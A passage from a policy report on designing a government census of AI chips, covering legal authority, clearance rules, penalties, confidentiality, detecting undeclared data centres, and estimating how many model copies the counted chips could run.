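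A government could not run a compute census just by adding chip counts to this survey. EIA based its cryptocurrency survey on laws about energy information, and asking for each chip's serial number would stretch those laws. The confidentiality law it plans to use would also generally prevent an AI agency from acting on a company's answers. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), which argues for data-centre transparency, traces EIA's origins to the energy shortages of the 1970s. That history makes EIA a sensible choice for collecting electricity figures, but the census needs an agency that can act on the answers it collects.

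### Commerce's proposal

Commerce had a more suitable power. According to BIS, its 2024 proposal followed a pilot survey earlier that year and would have amended the rules for the bureau's long-running surveys of the defence industry. Biden's order had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows presidents to demand information from companies important to national defence.

The reporting duty was vulnerable because it rested on an order that the next president could revoke, as Trump did. A later president could presumably revive the proposal as long as Congress keeps the act in force, but a successor could cancel it again. Operators would have little reason to build reporting systems for a census that might end after the next election, so a statute would be a safer basis for the duty.

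### Response rates in Europe and Texas

EU law requires data centres to report, but only about 36 per cent did so in the first round, in 2024, according to Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*. Czechia submitted nothing, and about one in six data centres reported in Ireland, where they are a major political issue. The foundation knew of no consequences for those that did not report.

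Many of the returns that did arrive were poor. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, a research group that worked on the first assessment, found returns showing a site's computers using more electricity than the whole building. Colocation operators often could not give figures for their customers' servers. Hinterholzer expects later rounds to go better and wants the system to flag mistakes as soon as an operator enters them.

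In Texas, by contrast, 95 per cent of projects answered ERCOT's much longer questionnaire. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) notes that ERCOT had stopped approving large grid connections until it finished the audit, so companies that wanted a connection had a good reason to help it finish. That is a likelier explanation for the high response rate than confidentiality. ERCOT's original promise to publish only combined figures may have helped, but European operators could also keep their answers from the public by claiming trade secrets, and most still didn't report.

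A deployment pause would give officials similar leverage. The agency could refuse to restart work on a developer's application until the developer, and every operator that rents it a large number of chips, had filed complete returns. A developer should not lose its place because an operator is late, so it could satisfy the rule by naming the operator and declaring its own chips at the site. The agency would need fines for banks, universities and drug companies that own large clusters but have no model awaiting approval, since the pause would give it no leverage over them.

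### Clearing the form

An American census would have to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which applies when a federal agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Sending the form to only nine cloud companies wouldn't avoid the law, because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) presumes by rule that a survey of most of an industry reaches at least ten. The agency publishes the proposed form and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends a revised version to OMB and publishes a second notice, which gives the public another 30 days to comment. OMB has up to 60 days to decide. If it approves the form, it assigns a control number valid for up to three years.

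Nobody can be penalised for ignoring a federal form that lacks a control number. An agency that skipped a step in obtaining one might still receive answers from cooperative companies, but it couldn't fine those that didn't respond.

This is too slow for a six-month pause. If the agency publishes its first notice on day 1 and spends two weeks revising the form after comments close, it would send the form to OMB on day 75. OMB would decide between day 105 and day 135. If operators then have 30 days to reply, the returns would arrive between day 135 and day 165. Under the timetable suggested earlier, the agency would publish draft rules by day 90 and final temporary rules by day 150, so it would have to write the draft without the census and might have to finish the final version without it too. This schedule also assumes that officials work quickly. For its routine survey of manufacturers,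 EIA (2026) published the first notice in February and the second on 5 May.

Emergency clearance would bring the returns in much sooner. If OMB took two days, as it did in 2024, operators could reply by about day 33. Approval lasts up to six months, long enough for one full count and an update. But the agency would have to show that waiting was likely to cause public harm, that something unforeseen had happened, or that normal clearance would disrupt the collection or make it miss a statutory or court-ordered deadline. EIA relied on public harm and could not defend that claim for a month.

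The deadline ground is much easier to prove, and Congress can create it by requiring the agency, in the law that imposes the pause, to complete the census within 60 days. Normal clearance cannot meet that deadline. Congress could also exempt the census from the Paperwork Reduction Act.

The form is best cleared before it is needed. A permanent approval law could require the agency to keep a cleared census form ready, so that a later pause would begin with a demand for returns. Consulting operators would also improve the questions, because they know which figures their inventory software can export. They would probably have told the Commission in advance that a colocation landlord cannot see its customers' servers.

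The Paperwork Reduction Act doesn't bind states. ERCOT began its audit after a directive from Governor Greg Abbott. But a state could count only the chips within its borders, and could not easily compel a company elsewhere to reveal who ultimately controls a tenant.

### Deadlines, signatures and penalties

Thirty days should be enough for a return that takes a few days to prepare. The agency should choose a reference date that has already passed, such as the last day of the month before the announcement, so that operators can't remove chips before the count. Operators would have to reconstruct the count from their records, but a company that rents out chips by the hour should know what it had running a few weeks ago.

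A named senior executive should sign each return and state that it is complete to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable search. Signing gives that executive a strong reason to check whether a subsidiary has left out a building. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so the census law needs a penalty for failing to send a return but not a new offence for false ones.

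The proposed penalties for failing to report vary widely. Under U.S. Senate bill S. 5616, the Under Secretary would have to fine a company that failed to report, but could choose any amount up to $1 million a day. Under H.R. 9183, the Environmental Protection Agency would first ask an operator that hadn't reported to correct the failure, and could penalize it only if no report arrived within six months of the due date, Broadband Breakfast reports. The bill doesn't set an amount. A six-month grace period is reasonable for a yearly environmental report, but if the census used the same rule, an operator could ignore the form for the whole pause without paying a fine.

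A flat daily maximum is also too crude, because the same fine affects small sites much more than large ones. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a site with 5,000 of them earns up to $240,000 a day, and a daily fine of $1 million would be about four times its income. For a site with 100,000, which earns up to $4.8 million a day, the same fine would be about a fifth. The agency could instead charge $10 per H100-equivalent per day. The smaller site would then owe $50,000 a day and the larger one $1 million, about a fifth of the maximum rental income in each case. If a company refuses to state how many chips it has, the agency could base the fine on the site's power supply and assume the site is full of the newest chips, which would usually make filing cheaper than staying silent.

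Honest mistakes need different treatment, because commercial inventories contain errors and an operator that discovers 800 forgotten chips should want to report them. The law could waive fines for errors that a company corrects before officials ask about them. The online form should immediately reject impossible answers, such as a power draw above the site's supply or a chip model that doesn't exist. It could also include Hinterholzer's check for buildings reported to use less electricity than their computers, which would take one line of code.

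To keep the count current during the pause, operators should send a short update within 15 days whenever a site gains or loses at least 5,000 H100-equivalents or changes hands. At the invented site described earlier, the operator would send an update when Orrin's 4,000 N2 chips arrive, because they add 10,000 H100-equivalents. The operator could report the replacement of a few hundred faulty chips in the next full return.

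### Confidentiality and publication

A complete list of large AI installations would be valuable to thieves, saboteurs, foreign intelligence services and competitors. If a rival learned that Kestrel, the AI developer in the earlier example, had just rented 40,000 new chips on a fast network, it could guess that a new model was coming and roughly when. A chip supplier that saw how badly a customer needed more capacity could charge that customer more.

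Researchers already estimate the size of the largest data center campuses from satellite pictures and planning documents, so keeping a well-known site off a public list would protect very little. Tenants, chip counts, network speeds and delivery dates are more sensitive because they are not visible from outside.

The public also has a fair claim to some of the information. People are being asked to accept a pause that delays products they might want, based on advice from officials who have seen figures the public hasn't. Local residents often know even less. According to Warren's office, data centres' contracts with utilities are often confidential, and landowners and public officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Publishing the list of sites would also help the agency, because a neighbour or local reporter might notice that one is missing.

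In Europe, letting companies decide what counts as secret has kept many data centres' energy figures from the public. The EU's energy-efficiency directive calls for operators to publish their figures unless doing so would reveal trade secrets, and operators say it would, the Green Web Foundation reports. They must still send the figures to the authorities, and the European Commission publishes combined totals. Journalists for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) asked for the underlying returns in all 27 member states, but many authorities refused, either because they did not have the data or because they considered it confidential. The Netherlands was among the most open countries, but only 44 of its 186 large data centres had public electricity figures, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*.

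Lighthouse Reports has taken the dispute to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. A site's electricity use clearly affects the environment, but the number of H100s a tenant rents is less directly connected to it. The public's right to see the compute census would therefore be weaker than its right to see the European energy returns, unless the legislature strengthened it.

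As a compromise, the Commission has proposed a public label for each site. According to the National Law Review, the label would grade energy efficiency from A to G based on how much power the building uses beyond what its computers need. But a huge site could earn an A and still use more electricity than a town, so any label for the compute census would need to show size.

Texas asked companies for permission to publish their answers, and almost none gave it. Apart from the switch to county locations, companies could not choose which answers to release, so a company with one sensitive answer had to withhold all of them. KEDT reports that an ERCOT executive told regulators it would not offer "an à la carte menu".

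The law should decide field by field who can see what, as in this arrangement:

| Who has access | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Public | County, operator, type of site and size band; national totals |
| State regulators and grid planners | Exact address, power supply, expected growth |
| Vetted researchers | Chip models, counts and network speeds, without company names |
| The review team and enforcement officials | Full returns, including tenants and emergency contacts |
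| A few census staff | Scrambled serial numbers |

Size bands might be 5,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents, 20,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000. These would let residents learn that a very large AI site operates nearby without showing rivals whether it had recently grown by a tenth. The researchers should work on the agency's own computers, because someone who knows the industry could probably identify a cluster of 60,000 chips even without its name.

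Totals can reveal a company's figures too. Suppose the agency publishes a state total of 200,000 H100-equivalents across four counties, one of which has a single operator. If it hides that county's figure but publishes figures for the other three that add up to 150,000, anyone can subtract and get 50,000. Statistical agencies prevent this by also hiding a second county's figure. The agency should apply the same rule to national totals by tenant or chip model, where one developer may account for most of the figure.

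American law also limits how far an agency can promise secrecy. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Most of a census return would probably qualify, but the agency might have to defend each refusal in court. A statute that lists the protected fields would be more reliable, and would also stop companies from claiming trade secrecy for basic details such as their county.

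Legal protection will not stop a hacker, and a more complete census is a more attractive target. The agency should store serial-number codes and tenants' names separately from addresses, log every search, and keep the full dataset off the internet. It should also eventually publish old returns, without addresses, contacts or security details, perhaps after three years, when operators will have replaced or outgrown much of the hardware and the chip counts will be of little use to competitors.

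## Checking whether installations are missing from the census

An operator can send in a wrong return or none at all. Suppose Alder Cloud, the invented operator in the earlier example, declares 18,000 H100s at a site that holds 20,000. Officials can visit the address and compare the count with the site's power figure. If Alder leaves out the whole site, they have no address or power figure to check. Every return could be accurate while the country's largest installation was missing, so officials need evidence from sources other than the operators to check that the census is complete.

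### South Africa's first nuclear inventory

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, faced this problem in South Africa in 1991. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July, and in September it agreed to declare its nuclear material and open it to inspection. Inspectors had usually concentrated on whether a country had measured its declared material correctly, but this time the agency's member states also asked whether the declaration was complete. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, that cases in Iraq and North Korea had led his colleagues to think "correctness is not good enough".

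The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes nine months of checks. South Africa first offered the operating records of a closed pilot plant that had made highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs. The IAEA team asked for more and got the plant's accounts, its electricity use since 1980, the records of a second enrichment plant and figures for imports. Enrichment takes a lot of electricity, so the team could use the meter readings to help estimate how much uranium the plant could have produced. Some of the records dated from the mid-1970s and had survived by luck, because agreements of this type require countries to keep records for only five years.

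The team compared the amount of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs, that went into each enrichment plant with the amount that came out, and neither plant's figures balanced. The pilot plant's managers had seen little value in the leftover depleted uranium and had no formal system for checking how they measured it. That might have explained the discrepancy, but the team couldn't prove it. The other evidence, including the electricity data, was consistent with the declared production. Inspectors saw every site they asked to see, including an air force target range in the Kalahari that the agency had chosen itself. But South Africa withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers.

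In September 1992, after nine months of checks, the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Its report did not mention a weapons programme. On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and later destroyed them, as von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) recount in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*. The inventory had included the bombs' uranium, which, Perricos recalled, South Africa had melted into ingots and put in a safe. Inspectors had seen no sign of nuclear testing at the Kalahari range, which South Africa had prepared for a test it never carried out. After the announcement, the agency added weapons experts to the team and widened the investigation, von Baeckmann and colleagues report.

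Officials running a compute census could report where they had looked and what they had found, but at most they could conclude that there was no evidence of a gap, not certify that nothing was missing. They might also get less help than inspectors got in South Africa, which had already given up its weapons and wanted inspectors to believe it. An operator that has deliberately left out a site does not want anyone to look. Old records could be as useful as they were at the pilot plant, so the census law should require chip sellers to keep theirs.

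### How small a site officials can find

In their 2025 proposal for an international agreement on superintelligence, Scher and colleagues rate the tools a government could use to find AI chips in its own country. In the table, "good" means very useful and "some" means somewhat useful but unreliable. Sizes are in H100-equivalents.

| Tool | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
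| Sales and supply-chain records | Good | Good | Good | Some | Some |
| Electricity monitoring | Some | Some | None | None | None |
| Satellite and aerial images | Good | Good | Some | None | None |
| Inspections | Good | Good | Good | Good | Some |
| Interviews and informants | Good | Good | Good | Good | Some |
| Whistleblowers | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Target date for registering sites | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |

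A site of 100,000 chips is rated easy to find, one of 10,000 probably easy, one of 1,000 uncertain and one of fewer than 100 hard. The target dates assume that governments have prepared and treat the search as an emergency, so an ordinary agency would need longer.

The proposal covers much smaller sites than a compute census needs to. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100s could complete in 12 days at full speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips about eight years at 40 per cent of full speed. The threshold suggested earlier for the census, 5,000 H100-equivalents at one site, falls between the sizes that are probably easy to detect and those where detection is uncertain. Officials should therefore expect to find most of the sites that could train a frontier model on their own, but to miss some of those just above the threshold.

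### Sales and customs records

Chip makers' records are the best place to start, because a handful of companies design most of the world's AI chips. A sales record shows the model, the number of chips, the date and the first buyer. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so officials could trace most of it through five companies' books. Officials would also need records from the firms that supply Google and Amazon with the chips they design for their own data centres. Broadcom, which supplies Google, shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s.

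Researchers without access to these records have to estimate sales. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia by dividing the company's AI chip revenue by an estimated average price. It estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, about 15 per cent fewer than the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed. In most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. A government that can demand shipping records would avoid most of this error.

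Sales records become less useful once a chip is resold. A reseller may know only its own customer, and a start-up that goes bankrupt may sell its servers at auction. The ratings are therefore lower for clusters of 100 chips or fewer, which smaller buyers are more likely to own.

Customs data help officials calculate the national total, which requires adding imports and subtracting exports. Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can also expose problems. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

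The $3.2 billion difference is hard to convert into a number of chips. At $35,000 per chip, a typical price for an H100 in a server, it would be about 91,000 H100s. At $45,000 per chip for newer GB200 systems, it would be 71,000 chips, equivalent to 178,000 H100s. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, since the standard trade categories cover [all kinds of computers]. Customs data can help estimate what entered a country, but they can't locate a building of any size, because the importer's address may be an office or a warehouse.

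This year's disputes over American export controls show how poor ownership records can be. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was accused of training models partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Without a reliable register of owners and tenants, which could settle such a dispute quickly, outsiders can only weigh the accusation against the denial.

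Estimates of China's total compute vary just as widely. The New York Times put Chinese companies' holdings at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million, partly because it included chips that Chinese users rent abroad. Its two methods, one based on chip supply and the other on the compute Chinese models would need, gave almost the same answer, but ChinaTalk considered the result accurate only to within a factor of ten. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the public figures for China as a lower bound.

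### Electricity and satellite images

Electricity companies know the address and size of every large grid connection. Officials could compare their customer lists with the census returns and the declarations from sites below the threshold, then ask about any large customer that appears in neither. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 14 megawatts if it uses H100s or 8 if it uses GB200s, and few other kinds of building use that much. A site with 1,000 H100s needs 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a hospital or a medium-sized factory, so it doesn't stand out.

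Environmental permits provide another list. Most data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, and in the United States these normally require an air-quality permit that shows the number of generators and how much power each can supply. Gas turbines need permits too, so the list also includes sites that generate their own electricity. But the generators sometimes meet only part of a site's peak demand, and a permit may describe plans that the company later changed.

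Satellite images show what a company has built. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. It counts and measures the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, then uses that to estimate the site's power and number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, the estimate for seven cooling towers was 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But when researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

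About 80 per cent of the group's estimates of computing power demand should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If the number of chips has the same error, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could appear to have anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000. An image can reveal a large undeclared site, but this margin of error is too wide to show that an operator has left a fifth of its chips off its census return.

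Images are also useful when companies' accounts are unreliable. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and satellite images of data centres in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee. Officials could use dated images to check whether a building was finished by the census's reference date.

Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 100 megawatts could run 50,000 GB200s, equal to 125,000 H100s. That is almost eight times the 16,100 H100s needed for a 180-day run of 10²⁶ operations. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, and consider images very useful for sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are probably judging whether a site can be recognised in an image, whereas Epoch AI must first work out which places to examine. It usually learns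 of a site from a news report, an announcement or a database before it buys detailed images. Officials would similarly need sales records or electricity data to know where to look.

### Inspections and whistleblowers

An inspector can count chips at a site of any size and see whether they are running. The 5,000 H100-equivalents at the reporting threshold would fit in 28 racks of GB200s, which one person could count in an hour. Choosing which buildings to visit is harder. Suppose operators declare that 1,300 sites are below the threshold, and five of those declarations are wrong. If officials visited 100 sites at random, they would have a one-in-three chance of finding any of the five. They would do better to start with sites whose electricity use or chip purchases don't match the declarations.

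Inspectors also need a legal right to enter. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. They can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. A census law should therefore set out how the agency will select sites.

Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors could also install cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. That might be reasonable between rival governments, but for most companies in a domestic census, a second visit would be enough.

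Whistleblowers can report a site that officials have no other reason to suspect, and can explain who uses it, which a satellite image can't show. A report is more likely when more people know about the site. If each person who knew had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it during the pause, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent for a site known to 200 people and about 10 per cent for one known to ten. Actual chances would vary with the reward, the protection from dismissal and whether staff know that their employer should have filed a return.

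Officials could interview builders, equipment suppliers and maintenance firms rather than wait for someone to come forward. Each of these firms may have worked at dozens of sites. A cooling contractor's customer list might include an installation that neither the operator nor its landlord had declared.

### Reconciling deliveries with declarations

Officials can also use the sales and customs records to check the census total. In this invented example, they subtract every known use from the number of chips delivered to a country.

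| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 5.0 million |
| Declared as installed | 4.3 million |
| Stored or in transit | 0.3 million |
| At sites below the threshold | 0.2 million |
| Retired | 0.1 million |
| Unexplained | 0.1 million |

The unexplained chips are 2 per cent of deliveries, but if the delivery figure could be wrong by 5 per cent, or 250,000 chips, the true gap could be anywhere from minus 150,000 to plus 350,000. A negative gap would mean that officials had accounted for more chips than the country had received. The upper figure exceeds the capacity of the world's biggest AI data centre in June 2025, which Epoch AI put at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Officials therefore can't rule out one very large undeclared site from the totals alone.

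Misjudging the usual delay between delivery and installation by two weeks could have a similar effect. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If deliveries to this country had grown at the same rate, the last two weeks would account for about 3.5 per cent of all the computing power it had ever received, or more than 170,000 H100-equivalents. The mistake could therefore create or hide a gap larger than the one in the table.

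The figure for small sites is also uncertain, because their operators declare only that they are below the threshold and don't list their chips. If these sites held 0.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 0.2 million, the unexplained amount would double. Errors can also cancel out. If two operators both declared the same 100,000 chips and another site with 100,000 was missing, the totals would match those of a complete census.

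Officials can learn more by matching individual chips. They could use the identifiers in the returns to remove every declared chip from the manufacturers' shipping lists, then see who bought the rest. Suppose one reseller bought 55,000 of the unexplained 100,000 H100-equivalents, a bankrupt start-up bought 15,000, and 400 small buyers bought the other 30,000. Officials should visit the reseller first, because its chips could fill a site more than three times the size needed for the 180-day training run. The start-up's liquidator should know who took its servers. Officials can check the small buyers later, because they bought an average of only 75 each.

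### World totals and known sites

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were operating. It also reports that the world's stock tripled that year, which implies sales of about 13 million H100 equivalents. If sales grew another 2.5-fold in 2026, the total would pass 50 million by the end of that year, though this is only a rough projection.

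The 4 million not yet operating were a fifth of everything sold, a much larger share than the stored and in-transit chips in the invented example. A three-month delay between sale and use would produce a gap of about this size when sales are growing so fast. A real reconciliation would therefore depend heavily on how well officials could track new chips not yet in use.

It would also involve larger numbers. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If the US share applies to the 20 million, the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 5 per cent error would be 720,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the size of the largest data centre in mid-2025.

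On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the data centres it had identified held 46 per cent of the world's operating AI compute, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a September figure of 44 per cent across 86 sites. The remaining compute is not necessarily secret, because the group concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of those in its database are in the United States. Even for a site it knows well, the group may not be able to tell which companies rent the chips.

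A list like this could help officials estimate how many sites their census had missed. Statistics offices check population censuses in a similar way, by carrying out a second survey and counting how many of its respondents also appear in the census. Suppose the compute census contains 190 sites, an independent list contains 100, and 95 appear on both. The census then includes 95 per cent of the sites on the independent list. If it also includes 95 per cent of all sites in the country, there are 200 in total and ten are missing from the census. Officials can contact the operators of the five missing sites that are on the independent list, but the other five are on neither list.

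The estimate is probably too low, because well-known sites are likely to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither. Officials could reduce the bias by making separate estimates for large and small sites, provided the independent list contained enough small ones. They should also compile the independent list without looking at the census returns, since a researcher who has seen the returns will more easily spot the sites already in them.

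## Using the census in the regulatory review

Officials can use a census to assess how widely a model could run and who controls the machines, but not whether the model is safe, because the same chips could run a homework helper or a program that breaks into banks.

| Decision | What the census contributes | What else officials need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model too dangerous to release? | Nothing direct | Capability tests, incident reports |
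| Should the developer start with a limited number of copies? | Chips the developer controls | The model's measured output on each type of chip |
| May the developer release the weights? | Operators that could run the model at scale | Capability tests, estimates for small and foreign operators |
| Who could train a successor? | Tenants with enough linked chips | Training plans, logs of chip use |
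| Who must receive an order to stop? | Operators, tenants and emergency contacts | A list of who is running the model |

Evidence about safety comes from testing a model and watching what happens after its release, neither of which involves counting chips. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, wants Congress to combine tests before release with reports of harm afterwards, because testing cannot find every risk.

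The number of copies matters once tests have found something worrying. If a model can break into computer systems, more copies can attack more systems in a day, though they may not be able to break into better-defended ones. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel mainly speeds up work, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. But many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, so officials shouldn't assume that more copies add only speed.

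If a model's weights are released, officials could use the census to learn who might offer the model to millions of people, but not to identify everyone who might misuse it. A model with a trillion parameters fits on 16 H100s, so a site with 5,000 H100s, the smallest the census would normally list, could hold about 310 copies. Thousands of smaller owners could run a few copies each, and the census wouldn't name them. An American census would also miss the 28 per cent of AI compute that has gone to other countries since 2022, based on figures in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

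Officials should add up each tenant's chips across sites when they list who could train a successor. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could be used together for a large training run.

An order to stop a closed model can usually go to its developer, which controls access. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down, WLRN reports. Once a developer has released the weights, an order would have to reach every operator running a copy, and the census would supply addresses for the large operators. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a model because inspectors would have to know about all of them. They suggest keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring the centre closely. The census could help officials choose which data centres to approve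 for this.

### How many copies could run

In this calculation, an agent is one continuously running session of a model. The number of agents that can run at once is the number of chips times the tokens each chip produces per second, divided by the tokens each agent uses per second.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, and each agent uses 50 tokens a second. The chips produce 100 million tokens a second, enough for 2 million agents. Running continuously, those agents would work as many hours a week as 8.4 million people with 40-hour jobs.

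The census supplies only the number and type of chips. Their output also depends on the model, the software that runs it, and how much text each agent has to keep in memory. With the same 100,000 chips, the answer could be any of these:

| Tokens per chip per second | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| 250 | 500,000 |
| 500 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 2 million |
| 4,000 | 8 million |

Errors of this size are realistic. Epoch AI estimates how many agents each chip can serve with an index based on the chip's arithmetic speed, memory and links to other chips. When it checked the index against a real test of Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip produced about half the predicted output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. An official relying on that prediction would expect 2 million agents where only about 1 million could run.

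Changing the model makes an even bigger difference. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips manufacturers could build from 2025 to 2027 could supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if they ran today's most capable models. If they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could supply the hours of 8 billion.

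The census also helps by showing which types of chips are installed, since some can run far more agents than others. In a benchmark that used DeepSeek V4 Pro, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents and each older H200 ran 1.4, according to Nvidia. At those rates, 100,000 GB300s could run 5.75 million agents, while 100,000 H200s could run 140,000. The GB300 does only about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H200, so officials who worked from H100-equivalents would miss most of the difference. They can't correct this with one fixed ratio, because in another Nvidia test the GB300's advantage per megawatt was up to 15 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. Nvidia has an interest in making its new chips look good, but even if it exaggerates, the ratio clearly varies with the model.

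The number of agents the chips can run also depends on the speed each agent needs, and it falls more than proportionally as that speed rises. Artificial Analysis, the independent tester behind the DeepSeek benchmark, notes that running more agents at once raises a system's total output but slows each agent down. The chips in the example could therefore run more than 4 million agents if each needed only 25 tokens a second, but fewer than 1 million if each needed 100.

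The census doesn't show how well a new model will run on the chips it counts, so officials should measure that themselves. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test that records how long each agent waits for its first token, how fast its output then arrives, and how much the whole system produces. An agency could run a similar test on every model awaiting approval, using the few chip types that make up most of the census, and multiply the results for each type by the number installed.

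The result would still be a maximum, because most chips are already in use. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If the developer in the example kept 70 per cent of its chips for training and older models, it could run 600,000 agents on the new model.

### How quickly a count goes out of date

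In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, capacity grows about 2.1-fold in six months (the square root of 4.6), so a count taken at the start of a six-month pause would show less than half the capacity present at the end.

Epoch AI expects slower growth. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales kept growing at that rate, total capacity would eventually grow at the same rate, or 1.8 times every six months. The next generation of chips should also bring a smaller improvement. By Epoch AI's index, the GB300 has eight times the capacity of the H200, while Nvidia's VR200 will have about 2.2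 times the capacity of the GB300.

The time capacity takes to grow by a given amount is 365 days × ln(1 + growth) ÷ ln(yearly multiple), where ln is the natural logarithm and 25 per cent growth is entered as 0.25.

| Growth since the count | At 4.6 times a year | At 3.3 times a year | At 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 days | 29 days | 36 days |
| 25% | 53 days | 68 days | 85 days |
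| 50% | 97 days | 124 days | 155 days |
| 100% | 166 days | 212 days | 265 days |

Quarterly returns are too infrequent if officials can tolerate growth of only 50 per cent since the last count, because returns take time to collect and check. If operators take 30 days to reply and officials take 30 days to check the answers, a quarterly count is 60 days old when the review team gets it and 150 days old when the next one replaces it. With capacity growing 4.6 times a year, the true total would then be between 1.3 and 1.9 times the team's figure. Monthly returns would reduce the upper figure only to 1.5, because most of the delay comes from collecting and checking.

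Prompt notice of large changes would help more. Under the rule suggested earlier, an operator would report within 15 days when a site gained or lost 5,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the fastest rate in the table, capacity grows by about 6 per cent in 15 days. Officials could use these notices to update the last full count, then correct the total with each quarterly return.

The trigger should be lower for the newest chips because they can run far more agents. Two thousand GB300s, or about 5,000 H100-equivalents, would trigger a notice and could run 115,000 agents at Nvidia's rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five thousand H200s would also trigger a notice but could run only 7,000 agents.

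Notices also deal with growth that comes in steps. The total computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Officials could adjust a national total for average growth, but an average wouldn't show which company had received the new chips.

Data centres' census returns would not record improvements in the models. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on a hard science test falls 13-fold a year, or 3.6-fold in six months. Some of that fall comes from newer chips and probably from competition, so the same hardware doesn't do 3.6 times as much work after six months. But some of it comes from smaller models that do as well as larger ones did before, and officials would notice this only by repeating their tests.

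### Three orders of work

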